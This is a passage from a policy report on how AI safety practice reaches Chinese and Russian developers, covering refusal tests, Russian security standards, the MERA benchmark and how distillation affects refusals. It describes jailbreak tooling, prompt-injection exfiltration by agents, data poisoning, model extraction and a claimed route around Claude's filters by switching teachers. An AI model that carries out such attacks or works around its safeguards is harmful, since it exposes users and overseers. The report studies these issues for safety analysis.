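The results also apply only to one way of using the model. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own service, which may block requests that the downloaded model answers. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's service, so its results better reflect what the company's customers encounter. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, which is the most informative approach because it shows how much the model and the guardrails each contribute.

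Results may also depend on the language of the test. If a company trained its model mainly to pass China's registration test, the refusals may work better in Chinese. A test in English would then understate the company's effort, though it would still show what an English-speaking attacker could get from the model. CAISI gives one result for each safeguard test, without separate figures for Chinese and English.

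Some of CAISI's testing choices favour the Chinese models. CAISI tested only attacks that use prompts and did not remove the models' refusal training, although an attacker could, so its results are a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

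## Which safety techniques have reached Russian developers?

Red-teaming has reached Russia mainly as a branch of information security, which protects AI systems from hackers. Russian companies and agencies have published much less about the harm a model could do. Sber has released a few harmlessness scores, and Russian researchers publish on interpretability. But neither Sber nor Yandex seems to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation, a misalignment evaluation or a frontier safety framework.

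There is less evidence about Russian developers than about Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Russian companies, and the institutes that tested GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro don't seem to have published similar tests of Russian models. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, their trade alliance and the security industry.

### What Sber and Yandex publish

The GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes in detail how Sber builds its models. Safety is one of several criteria that professional trainers apply to example dialogues, along with accuracy, attention to context and following instructions. The team also put a "censorship filter" on the API to reduce inappropriate content. The paper doesn't define what the trainers count as unsafe or report how often the filter catches such content.

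The later training of one of the open models used about 250,000 examples, of which 34% were general knowledge from the web, 16% science, 16% the use of external software, 12% text editing and 10% chats. No category covers harmful requests, although the chats may include some. The filter is part of Sber's service, so people who download the three open models don't get it. DeepSeek had the same problem with R1 but measured how much worse the model did without its filter. The GigaChat team gives no such comparison.

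The model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, a later flagship, describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the better one. Developers can use DPO to teach refusals, but Sber's card mentions only other aims, such as preventing endless loops. An earlier preview version had no full DPO stage, but Sber still published its weights.

For version 3.1, Sber also expanded the training material on biology, chemistry and medicine, among other difficult subjects. After such a change, a developer with a frontier safety framework might check whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Sber reports no such check in its model card or in *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B*, the card it published under its ai-sage account for a much smaller version.

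The card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* has a two-sentence section called "Alignment". One sentence lists the training stages, and the other credits reinforcement learning with better instruction following and better results in side-by-side comparisons of answers. Sber uses "alignment" to mean making a model useful and popular, whereas safety researchers usually mean making it behave as its developers intend, even when nobody is checking.

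Yandex publishes even less. It launched its current models in October 2025 and described them as its most powerful in *Alice, what's new?* (2025). In May 2026 it added a cheaper model for businesses, Alice AI LLM Flash. According to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026), the developers say it beats OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of cases. Yandex doesn't seem to have published a safety report for these models. The GigaChat team, a competitor, complains that Yandex isn't transparent about the training and design of its older YandexGPT models.

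### Red-teaming as information security

In April 2025, Yandex extended its bug bounty, which dates from 2012, to the text model YandexGPT, the image model YandexART and the systems around them. Outside researchers can earn money for finding flaws that disrupt how a model works or learns, or that let an attacker use it to interfere with other Yandex services. The most serious category includes flaws that expose a model's configuration, hidden instructions or other sensitive data.

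Inaccurate answers and incorrect images don't qualify. A researcher could earn a reward for getting YandexGPT to reveal its hidden instructions, but not for getting it to recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. This is a sensible limit for a bug bounty, because anyone can produce many wrong answers. But the announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks that produce dangerous instructions, so it gives researchers little reason to look for them, whereas Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks.

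Yandex also reports regular internal audits and research into attacks on neural networks. It gives as examples protection against floods of automated requests and a centre that monitors for suspicious activity. These measures keep the service running and protect its data, but they don't show what a user could get the model to do.

Sber's main contribution is a threat model, a catalogue of ways an AI system could be attacked. It describes 70 threats to generative and predictive AI, at stages from collecting the data to connecting a finished model to other software. www1.ru's *Russia's First Cyber Threat Model for AI Systems Presented by Sberbank* reports that the catalogue also covers the possible consequences for data privacy and integrity.

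Shoitov's *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a presentation from the digital ministry, explains several attacks that target the model itself. An attacker can poison a model by slipping false examples into its training data, or copy it by sending many questions and collecting the answers. A dangerous-capability evaluation instead addresses the risk that an attacker could use a properly working model to harm someone else.

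Russian testers have plenty of tools for attacking chatbots. *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* (Basharin, 2026) lists foreign open-source programs such as Nvidia's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, along with the Russian commercial products AppSec.GenAI and HiveTrace. Russian developers have also released LLAMATOR, an open-source program in which one language model writes attacks on a chatbot and another judges whether they worked.

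Some Russian research comes closer to red-teaming as American laboratories practise it. In *Development of a red-teaming dataset for defending large language models against attacks*, Alekseevskaia, Arkhipenko and Turdakov (2024) set out to expand existing collections of malicious prompts so that developers could train models to resist them. All three researchers work at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Russian specialists therefore know and use the technique, but neither Sber nor Yandex seems to have disclosed how well its own models resist jailbreaks.

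### The MERA benchmark

The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Sber and Yandex, runs a Russian-language benchmark called MERA. Most of its tasks test knowledge, logic and language, but four concern safety or ethics. They cover honest, helpful and harmless answers (ruHHH), hate speech (ruHateSpeech), rewriting toxic text (ruDetox) and moral judgment (ruEthics).

The foreign influence is clearest in ruHHH, a Russian adaptation of a set of questions that Anthropic published in 2021. Each question contains a request and two possible answers, and the model has to pick the better one. The ruEthics task uses Russian texts but takes its five moral categories, such as justice and virtue, from an American dataset. The ruDetox task uses toxic comments from Russian websites.

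MERA's *GigaChat Lite* (2024) gives the July 2024 results for a small Sber model with seven billion parameters. MERA publishes percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct choices on ruHHH:

| Quality tested | Questions | Correct choices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 61 | 44 | 72.1% |
| Helpful | 59 | 43 | 72.9% |
| Harmless | 58 | 47 | 81.0% |
| All | 178 | 134 | 75.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so GigaChat Lite scored halfway between chance and a perfect score. MERA's *GigaChat-Pro* (2024) reports 76.4% for the larger, 30-billion-parameter model, only two more correct choices than Lite. On hate speech, the larger model did worse, with 75.1% against Lite's 77.4%.

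By 2025, Sber's results had improved considerably. The GigaChat team reports that GigaChat 2 MAX scored 94.8% on the harmless questions, the same as MERA's human benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93.1%, GPT-4o 86.2% and DeepSeek V3 79.3%. But there are only 58 questions, so GigaChat's lead over Claude is a single answer. Mixtral-8x22B, an older open-weight model from France, had the highest score in the comparison, 96.6%.

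Like Z.ai's SafetyBench results, these scores measure whether a model recognises a harmless answer, not whether it gives one when a user tries to jailbreak it.

Some of the other figures are too unreliable to support any conclusion. Both GigaChat models had a low score of 42.9% on hate speech against migrants, but this matches three correct answers out of seven. MERA's ruEthics test measures how closely a model's moral judgments follow human labels, on a scale from −1 to 1. GigaChat Lite's scores ranged from −0.35 to −0.20 and the larger model's from −0.49 to −0.32. These scores could mean that both models tended to disagree with people, the larger, more capable one more strongly, but a difference in how the test codes answers and labels seems at least as likely.

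None of the four tasks counted towards MERA's overall rating, so a developer could rank first with poor safety results. Sber's model cards for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and 3.5 Ultra give a total MERA score but no separate results for these tasks. Sber therefore disclosed less about harmlessness for these newer, more capable models than it did in 2025.

MERA also has close ties to Sber. Alena Fenogenova, who is listed first on the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark, worked on evaluation for GigaChat and supervised its research. An outside test would be stronger evidence, though these ties don't make the scores wrong.

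### Interpretability in Russian research

The GigaChat team has published one small interpretability study of its own mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model studied contains 64 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The team wanted to find out whether particular experts specialise in particular subjects.

The researchers gave the model passages from a public collection of texts and counted how often the router chose each expert, adjusting for passage length. Passages on the same subject produced similar patterns, with recognisable groups for sport, cooking, biology and programming. For each subject, they identified the experts that the router chose at least three times as often as expected. When they made the router favour the sports experts, the model wrote about sport.

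This is steering, as in Alibaba's work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the method is simpler. The team warns that the method may damage the model's general command of language. In principle, a developer could use it to find and suppress a model's experts on dangerous chemistry, but the team does not propose any safety use. Sber has published the code, so other developers can try this.

More advanced work comes from researchers outside the GigaChat team. In 2025, a group at T-Bank, a large online bank that also develops language models, published a way to follow SAE features from layer to layer in Google's Gemma 2 and used it to steer the model. Researchers at AIRI, a Moscow institute, searched a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for features linked to reasoning. Strengthening some of these features made the model reason longer and solve more problems. Researchers at Skoltech, a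 technical university near Moscow, used SAEs to study how machine-written text differs from human writing.

These groups use the same tools as American and Chinese researchers. But they studied models from Google and DeepSeek, and none of the three projects checked a Russian model for deception before its release. Sber could easily find people to run such checks, since AIRI is its research partner. The AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026) reports that the two published 440 scientific papers in 2025. It highlights a robot, a speech recognition model and the use of GigaChat on the International Space Station, but no safety research.

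### Security standards and the consortium

The government's rules follow the same information-security approach. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which sets rules for protecting state data, included AI in its Order No. 117. The order applies to the information systems of state bodies, state enterprises and state institutions, and took effect on 1 March 2026, according to ibtrans.ru (2026). It is one of several documents that now cover AI security:

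| Document | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FSTEC Order No. 117 | AI in state information systems | Binding since March 2026 |
| Consortium's testing method | AI systems from first data to daily use | Guidance for testers |
| Bank of Russia recommendations | AI in financial companies | Voluntary, June 2026 |
| ISP RAS standard for secure AI software | How developers build AI software | Draft in May 2026 |

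Basharin leads a working group in the Consortium for Research on the Security of AI Technologies, a state-backed network of agencies, institutes and companies. He explains that one paragraph of Order No. 117 requires organisations to protect AI data, models and parameters, and that another requires them to set statistical criteria for unreliable answers and respond to such answers. A state agency is therefore legally required to deal with its chatbot's unreliable answers, but neither paragraph defines what level of capability is dangerous.

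The consortium's testing method contains 117 requirements (the match with the order's number is a coincidence). Basharin ranks about 25 of them as the most important, based on what regulators demand, how irreversible the damage could be and how common the threat is. They include checks for poisoned data, leaks of personal information, jailbreaks and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Testers should attack the model before release, then run filters and watch for changes once it is in use.

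Much of the method comes from two guides by OWASP, the international group of security specialists that Chinese testers also cite, and from the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Basharin estimates that software can handle 70–80% of the work. People have to do the rest, such as staging an attack in which hidden instructions make an agent use its tools to send out confidential data.

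The consortium has tried its approach on four systems in three regions. Shoitov describes pilot projects on speech recognition in Novosibirsk, video recognition on Sakhalin, and, in Tatarstan, a system for farmland photographs and a model called GosPrompt. Each region fills in a questionnaire and hands over its system, or gives access to it, for testing. The consortium then recommends fixes. Only GosPrompt is generative, so the pilots provide little evidence about models like GigaChat.

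Russian tools for testing language models are also at an early stage. *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* (Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, 2026) describes a testing platform from ISP RAS. By May 2026, the platform could check models that work with images, tables, time series and video, but support for models that classify text was still to come. The institute tests large language models with a separate system, which can rephrase questions in more than ten ways to see whether a model's answers stay the same.

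Their draft national standard would require developers to control their training data, secure the training process and simulate attacks on the finished software. They argue that officials should demand only what existing tools can check, which avoids rules that companies can meet only on paper. This approach also makes tests for deception or loss of control unlikely in the near future, unless Russian institutes adopt existing foreign tools for such tests.

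The Bank of Russia has issued separate advice for banks. *AI security in finance* (2026) is the central bank's first document to classify the risks of AI and describe possible attacks on AI systems, with special attention to critical processes such as payments. The advice is relevant to Sber as a bank that uses AI, but it doesn't include criteria for when a new GigaChat model is safe to release.

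The institutions in charge probably explain much of this emphasis. The consortium draws on the Academy of Cryptography and on security companies, and FSTEC's job is to protect information. People from these organisations naturally think first about intruders, leaks and sabotage. In his presentation, Shoitov separates people's "fears", which include AI that changes its own algorithms without outside control, from "concrete risks" such as data leaks, financial losses and the loss of control over critical infrastructure. Neither list includes biological or chemical weapons.

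Basharin plans to extend the method to agents and to cover reward hacking, limits on autonomy and tests in simulated environments. This would bring the consortium's work much closer to misalignment evaluations.

### Traditional values

Russia also has its own form of content safety. In July 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a law creating two official categories of model, "sovereign" and "national". According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026), both must comply with Russian law and with traditional spiritual and moral values. A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, strong families, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

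RAPSI's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) explains that models need official confirmation that they comply. These rules apply from 1 March 2027. The law itself creates no new offences or penalties. The requirement covers only sovereign and national models, whereas China's registration test covers almost every chatbot open to the public. A Russian developer that doesn't need either status could apparently skip the confirmation, though it might lose government customers.

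The law covers models with at least one billion parameters, which would include the smallest GigaChat 3.1 model, at ten billion. This size threshold is too low to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes an earlier draft law, from spring 2026, that would have required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law. Federal agencies would also have checked the security of "trusted" models. RAPSI's detailed account of the July law mentions neither requirement.

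Accounts of the law also differ on labels for AI-generated content. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that labels on audio and images are compulsory. RAPSI reports that large platforms only have to make labelling possible and that users decide whether to use it. RAPSI's account is more convincing because it adds that parliament rejected an amendment to make labels compulsory.

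The SLAVA benchmark shows how a test of values could work. ISP RAS and RANEPA, a state university that trains officials, built it from about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, politics and geography, each graded by how provocative it is. Padaryan and colleagues write that the benchmark uses official sources close to the Russian state's position. A high score may therefore reflect accurate historical knowledge, repetition of the official view, or both.

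So far, political training seems to have affected GigaChat less than some Chinese models. *iva's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of a GigaChat 3 preview with 21 questions on subjects sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. In Russian, the model refused three questions and gave three answers with a pro-Russian bias. In English, it refused two and showed no such bias. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave biased answers to 19 of 21 comparable questions about China, in both English and Chinese.

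This was a quick check in which Claude wrote the questions and judged the answers. It used the downloaded preview, which had no full DPO stage, and ran it without the filter that Sber applies on its service. Sber's customers may therefore get more cautious or more partisan answers than those in the test.

Sber presents these values as a selling point. Its first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, admitted in June 2026 that the sovereign models it offers to other countries would at first be slower than foreign rivals and in some areas less clever. "But it will correspond to traditional values", he added (quoted in Kohanets, *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at "Traditional Values"*, 2026). He also said that foreign partners can download GigaChat but lack the specialists to keep it from producing content their countries consider undesirable. Sber therefore has a commercial reason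 to improve its control over what a model says, but no similar reason to measure whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

### Ethics codes instead of thresholds

No Russian developer seems to have published a level of dangerous capability at which it would delay or stop a release, and no Russian company signed the Seoul commitments. Russian developers have instead signed two voluntary ethics documents.

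Sber and Yandex are the first two names on *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*, the AI Alliance's list of signatories to the 2021 AI ethics code. Under the code, developers should respect people's rights, assess risks, avoid harm and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. A clause on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable, encourages developers to cooperate against possible threats from "strong" AI and calls for state control of its use.

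The clause predates almost all frontier safety frameworks, but it doesn't define strong AI, require a test or name anyone who could halt a project. A 2024 declaration on generative AI adds general principles, including safety, transparency and the prevention of misuse. Neither document sets capability thresholds or commits companies to running dangerous-capability evaluations.

The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* shows that Andrey Neznamov, who heads a Sber centre for human-centred AI, also chairs the commission that implements the code. A Sber employee therefore leads the body that should check whether companies such as Sber keep their commitments. The council also includes lawyers, academics and a priest who is secretary of the Russian Orthodox Church's commission on bioethics. This group is better suited to debating values than to deciding whether a model can write malware.

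### Do weaker models need fewer tests?

There is a good argument that frontier-risk tests matter less for Russian models. By Sber's own figures, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is well behind DeepSeek V3.2 at command-line tasks. A criminal who wants help with hacking can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro for free and has no obvious reason to choose GigaChat. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning in their November 2026 framework for open-weight models, which calls for only light checks on models well below the frontier. Sber could reasonably spend less on such tests than Anthropic does.

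Sber and Yandex have not disclosed even light checks, though, and the capability gap can narrow quickly. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 42.6%. Sber has since said that GigaChat 4 can work alone for several hours. If a company waits until its model is dangerous to build tests, it will have to learn how to run them under pressure.

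The argument is also stronger for misuse than for accidents or loss of control. A criminal can choose the best model available, but a Russian ministry may have to use a domestic one. If an agent in the ministry's computer system deletes records or follows instructions hidden in an email, the existence of a better foreign model doesn't reduce the harm. The risk then depends on what the agent can access and who monitors it. GigaChat may therefore need misalignment tests more urgently than tests of whether it can help make biological weapons.

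Sber's benchmarks don't show how dangerous its models are, because a low score for coding doesn't rule out useful knowledge of biology. Sber could find out at fairly low cost, since the British institute's Inspect testing software and the CyBench hacking puzzles are both free. Outsiders can run the same tests on GigaChat's published weights, but not on Yandex's most capable models unless Yandex gives them access.

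## Does safety training carry over when one model is built from another?

Some safety training carries over, but developers can't rely on it. A model built on another model's weights often keeps part of the original's safety training, although even harmless further training can weaken it. A model trained on another model's answers mostly learns what those answers contain, and they may contain few refusals. This matters for Russian companies that build on Chinese weights, and for the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

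### Starting from another developer's weights

A developer can download an open-weight model and continue training it. The developer might start with a large amount of new text, for example in Russian, and then use sample conversations and reinforcement learning. Each stage adjusts the model's parameters to fit the new material. This can change the parameters behind its refusals, because ordinary training does nothing to preserve them.

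A new model can inherit refusals, tone and political limits if it is built from a finished chat version, but a base model has few of these to pass on. Neither version comes with the original developer's filters.

Stanford HAI reports that in September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were built from Chinese models.

### Learning from another model's answers

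In distillation, the developer sends prompts to a "teacher" model, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains a "student" model to produce similar text. A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token, but an outsider who pays for access normally gets only text.

The student model tends to pick up the teacher's style and way of reasoning, since every answer it trains on shows them. Its training data includes refusals only if the developer asks the teacher harmful questions and keeps the refusals as examples. A company that wants a model to write better code has little reason to do either.

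Developers can also deliberately use one model's answers to train political limits into another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

A student model can even acquire a teacher's hidden behaviour from unrelated text. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes this effect, known as subliminal learning. The 2025 experiments that introduced the idea found it mainly when both models had the same starting point, so Kimi is unlikely to pick up Claude's caution this way.

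### Do refusals survive harmless training?

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested both routes on small chat models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They trained each one on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with nothing harmful among them. In the fine-tuning runs, the model learned from the reference answers alone. In the distillation runs, it also learned from a larger model of the same family, by making this sum as small as possible:

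L = 0.5 × L_CE + 0.5 × L_KD

L_CE is small when the student gives the reference answer a high probability, and L_KD is small when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Neither term rewards the student for keeping its refusals.

The researchers also compared examples formatted as plain text to examples formatted with the special markers that separate the user's turn from the chatbot's. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on two benchmarks, so lower figures mean a safer model.

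| Model and benchmark | Before | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, chat | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 28.7% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
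| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Safety got worse in 22 of the 24 comparisons, though by less than one percentage point in five of those 22. Plain text usually preserved more of the refusals, but the chat format made the models better at following ordinary instructions. A developer that looks only at usefulness would therefore choose the chat format, even though it usually preserves fewer refusals.

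The researchers attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their results suggest that the combination of the student's and teacher's formats matters more. When only Gemma's training examples had chat markers, its SORRY-Bench figure rose by two points, but when the teacher's did too, it rose by 35. The researchers also found that distillation in the chat format weakened the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so a developer with interpretability tools might be able to spot the problem before release.

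These models have two or three billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small add-on to each, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a flagship model. But the results show that a developer can accidentally damage a model's refusals, even without using harmful data.

### The small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. A team at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, used a benchmark with the same five groups of risks as China's national standard, so their results concern content safety. They give these averages:

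| What the team measured | Qwen and Llama chat models | Distilled from R1 | After extra safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content correctly identified | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responsible answers | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful answers | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

On average, the distilled models did slightly worse on three measures but gave fewer harmful answers. Results varied widely between models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 91.6% to 81.9% at identifying risky content, while the eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 69.2% to 76.5%. All six refused fewer questions that invited discrimination.

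However, the comparison is flawed because the team used chat versions of Qwen and Llama as the "before" models, while DeepSeek built five of its six models from versions without that chat training. Those five models had few refusals to lose, and may have learned some from R1's examples.

Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model can be compared directly before and after distillation from R1. Its score for identifying risky content fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but it refused slightly more risky questions and gave half as many harmful answers. Distillation therefore did not simply erase the model's safety training.

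Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers in 12% of 1,260 tests, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. They didn't test the original Llama model, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from distillation.

In the China Unicom study's most encouraging result, extra training on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples more than made up for the safety losses and lowered coding scores by at most 4.1%. A company that retrains someone else's model can therefore repair this kind of damage with fairly little extra training, if it tests for it.

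### Passing on safety deliberately

Distillation can also pass on safety behaviour when a developer designs it to. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Its students learned the safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests as the teacher did, and this result held for four models.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that some larger and more capable teacher models were worse at making certain student models safe. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost about half of its general usefulness after learning from the reasoning of a very small teacher, the smallest R1 model. The paper attributes some of the unsafe behaviour that remained after safety training to the student's original base model.

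Safety training is less likely to carry over when the student model's training data contains no refusals. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) examines models trained only on a medical model's harmless answers and concludes that the original's safety training doesn't carry over. A company that collected only Claude's best coding answers would have similar training data.

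### Russian models built on Chinese weights

The Russian online bank T-Bank built the first version of its T-pro model on Qwen 2.5 and the second, from July 2025, on Qwen3. In its model card, T-Bank makes users responsible for any further training and oversight needed to meet ethical and safety standards. The bank doesn't seem to have published a comparison of T-pro's refusals with those of the original Qwen models.

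In February 2025, Yandex launched YandexGPT 5 Pro, which it had trained starting from the weights of a Qwen 2.5 base model. The Qwen model had little refusal training, so YandexGPT's refusals presumably come mostly from Yandex's own later work.

Sber presents GigaChat as its own model. Sber's Hugging Face account, ai-sage, describes the architecture and training text of GigaChat 3.1 and doesn't mention a foreign starting model. GigaChat borrows design ideas from DeepSeek, but copying a design doesn't copy trained parameters, so it doesn't carry over refusals. The training material includes about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and Sber doesn't name the models that wrote it. Some of GigaChat's behavior could have come from foreign models through this text, but there is no public evidence either way.

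Alibaba has trained its Qwen chat models to handle Chinese politics cautiously, while Russian law will require "sovereign" and "national" models to respect Russian traditional values. A Russian company that retrains Qwen to fit those values could accidentally weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests, as Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest. The company would notice only if it ran the same safety tests before and after retraining.

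### The allegations about Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

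Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further, accusing seven Chinese companies. SenseTime is one of them, but the report doesn't give its total number of exchanges (each a request and its answer).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
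| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. If so, tests of those services at the time may have partly measured Claude's safeguards.

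The American government made its own accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Claude Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most powerful public model.

The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba hadn't answered the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In that article, Tian Feng, former head of SenseTime's research institute, calls distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

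The Chinese government rejected the US claim about Kimi K3 and said the country's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim.

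Moonshot employee Randy Xia gave a more specific answer, pointing out that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it doesn't address Anthropic's broader allegation. That allegation mostly concerns the older Opus models, and the alleged activity began months earlier.

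Anthropic's evidence is detailed but hard for outsiders to check. The company says it identified the February campaigns from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the allegations to argue for export controls. The number of exchanges indicates how much text a company collected, but not how much of it was used to train a particular model.

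Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards. By September it was saying that the safeguards don't transfer. This is true of its external filters, but the experiments on small models suggest that trained refusals can sometimes pass to a student model. Anthropic hasn't published a test of how many of Claude's refusals survive in Kimi, Qwen or GLM.

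### Did Claude's filters hold back Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 was much weaker at building software attacks than its general benchmark scores suggest. The Decoder suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for hacking help, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few sophisticated attacks. A model trained on those answers could become good at programming without learning to exploit difficult flaws. If so, Claude's safeguards would have limited Kimi's capabilities even though they didn't make Kimi more likely to refuse.

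Anthropic's account of Z.ai gives some support for this. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the filters, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. GLM-5.3 then scored far higher than its predecessor at exploiting flaws. But Z.ai had also let the model practise hacking in controlled environments, so the improvement could have come from the copying or the practice.

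However, Anthropic also reports that in its own experiments, distillation from a frontier model could help a student model reach dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology even when the examples contained little about those subjects. Better general reasoning seems to improve many skills at once. If this effect is strong, a lack of hacking answers in the training examples wouldn't by itself explain K3's low scores.

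The explanation is a conjecture because nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 learned from. Moonshot may have given the model less practice at exploiting flaws, a difficult skill that ordinary programming tests hardly measure. K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement three months later fits either explanation, since Moonshot could have added practice, used better teacher models, or both.

A controlled experiment could test The Decoder's explanation. Researchers would train three copies of the same base model: one on Claude answers that passed the filters, one on a similar set that included the blocked answers, and one on no Claude answers. They would then compare the copies on ordinary programming and on building attacks. If the explanation is right, the first two would program about equally well, but only the second would be good at building attacks. If the third showed the same gap between programming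 and attacks as the first, the filters would be an unlikely cause.

Anthropic is best placed to run this experiment because it can switch off its own filters and keep the resulting models private. Moonshot could provide more direct evidence by letting an auditor inspect K3's training data.

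## What do domestic-technology mandates do to the spread?

Domestic-technology mandates seem to have slowed the spread of safety techniques only a little, because they apply to chips, software and finished models, while the techniques spread mostly through papers and free code. The most visible drawback is that Chinese engineers spend time adapting models to domestic chips, though it is unclear how much of that time would otherwise have gone to safety. Mandates can also help safety techniques spread. Russia plans to have accredited laboratories attack any model whose developer wants official status, which will bring advantages in government purchasing.

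### The rules on chips, software and models

| Country | Rule | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Procurement standards for computers | December 2023 | Government offices must buy processors and operating systems that have passed a state review |
| China | Guideline on registered models | February 2024 | Public chatbots built on another company's model |
| China | Domestic chips in data centres | Reported in November 2025 | New data centres with state funding |
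| Russia | Register of domestic software | 2016 | State buyers must justify buying software that isn't on it |
| Russia | Presidential Decree No. 166 | Purchases from 2022, use from 2025 | Foreign software in the critical infrastructure of state bodies and many state-linked companies |
| Russia | Law on large AI models | September 2026, with key parts from March 2027 | The government may reserve some uses for Russian models |

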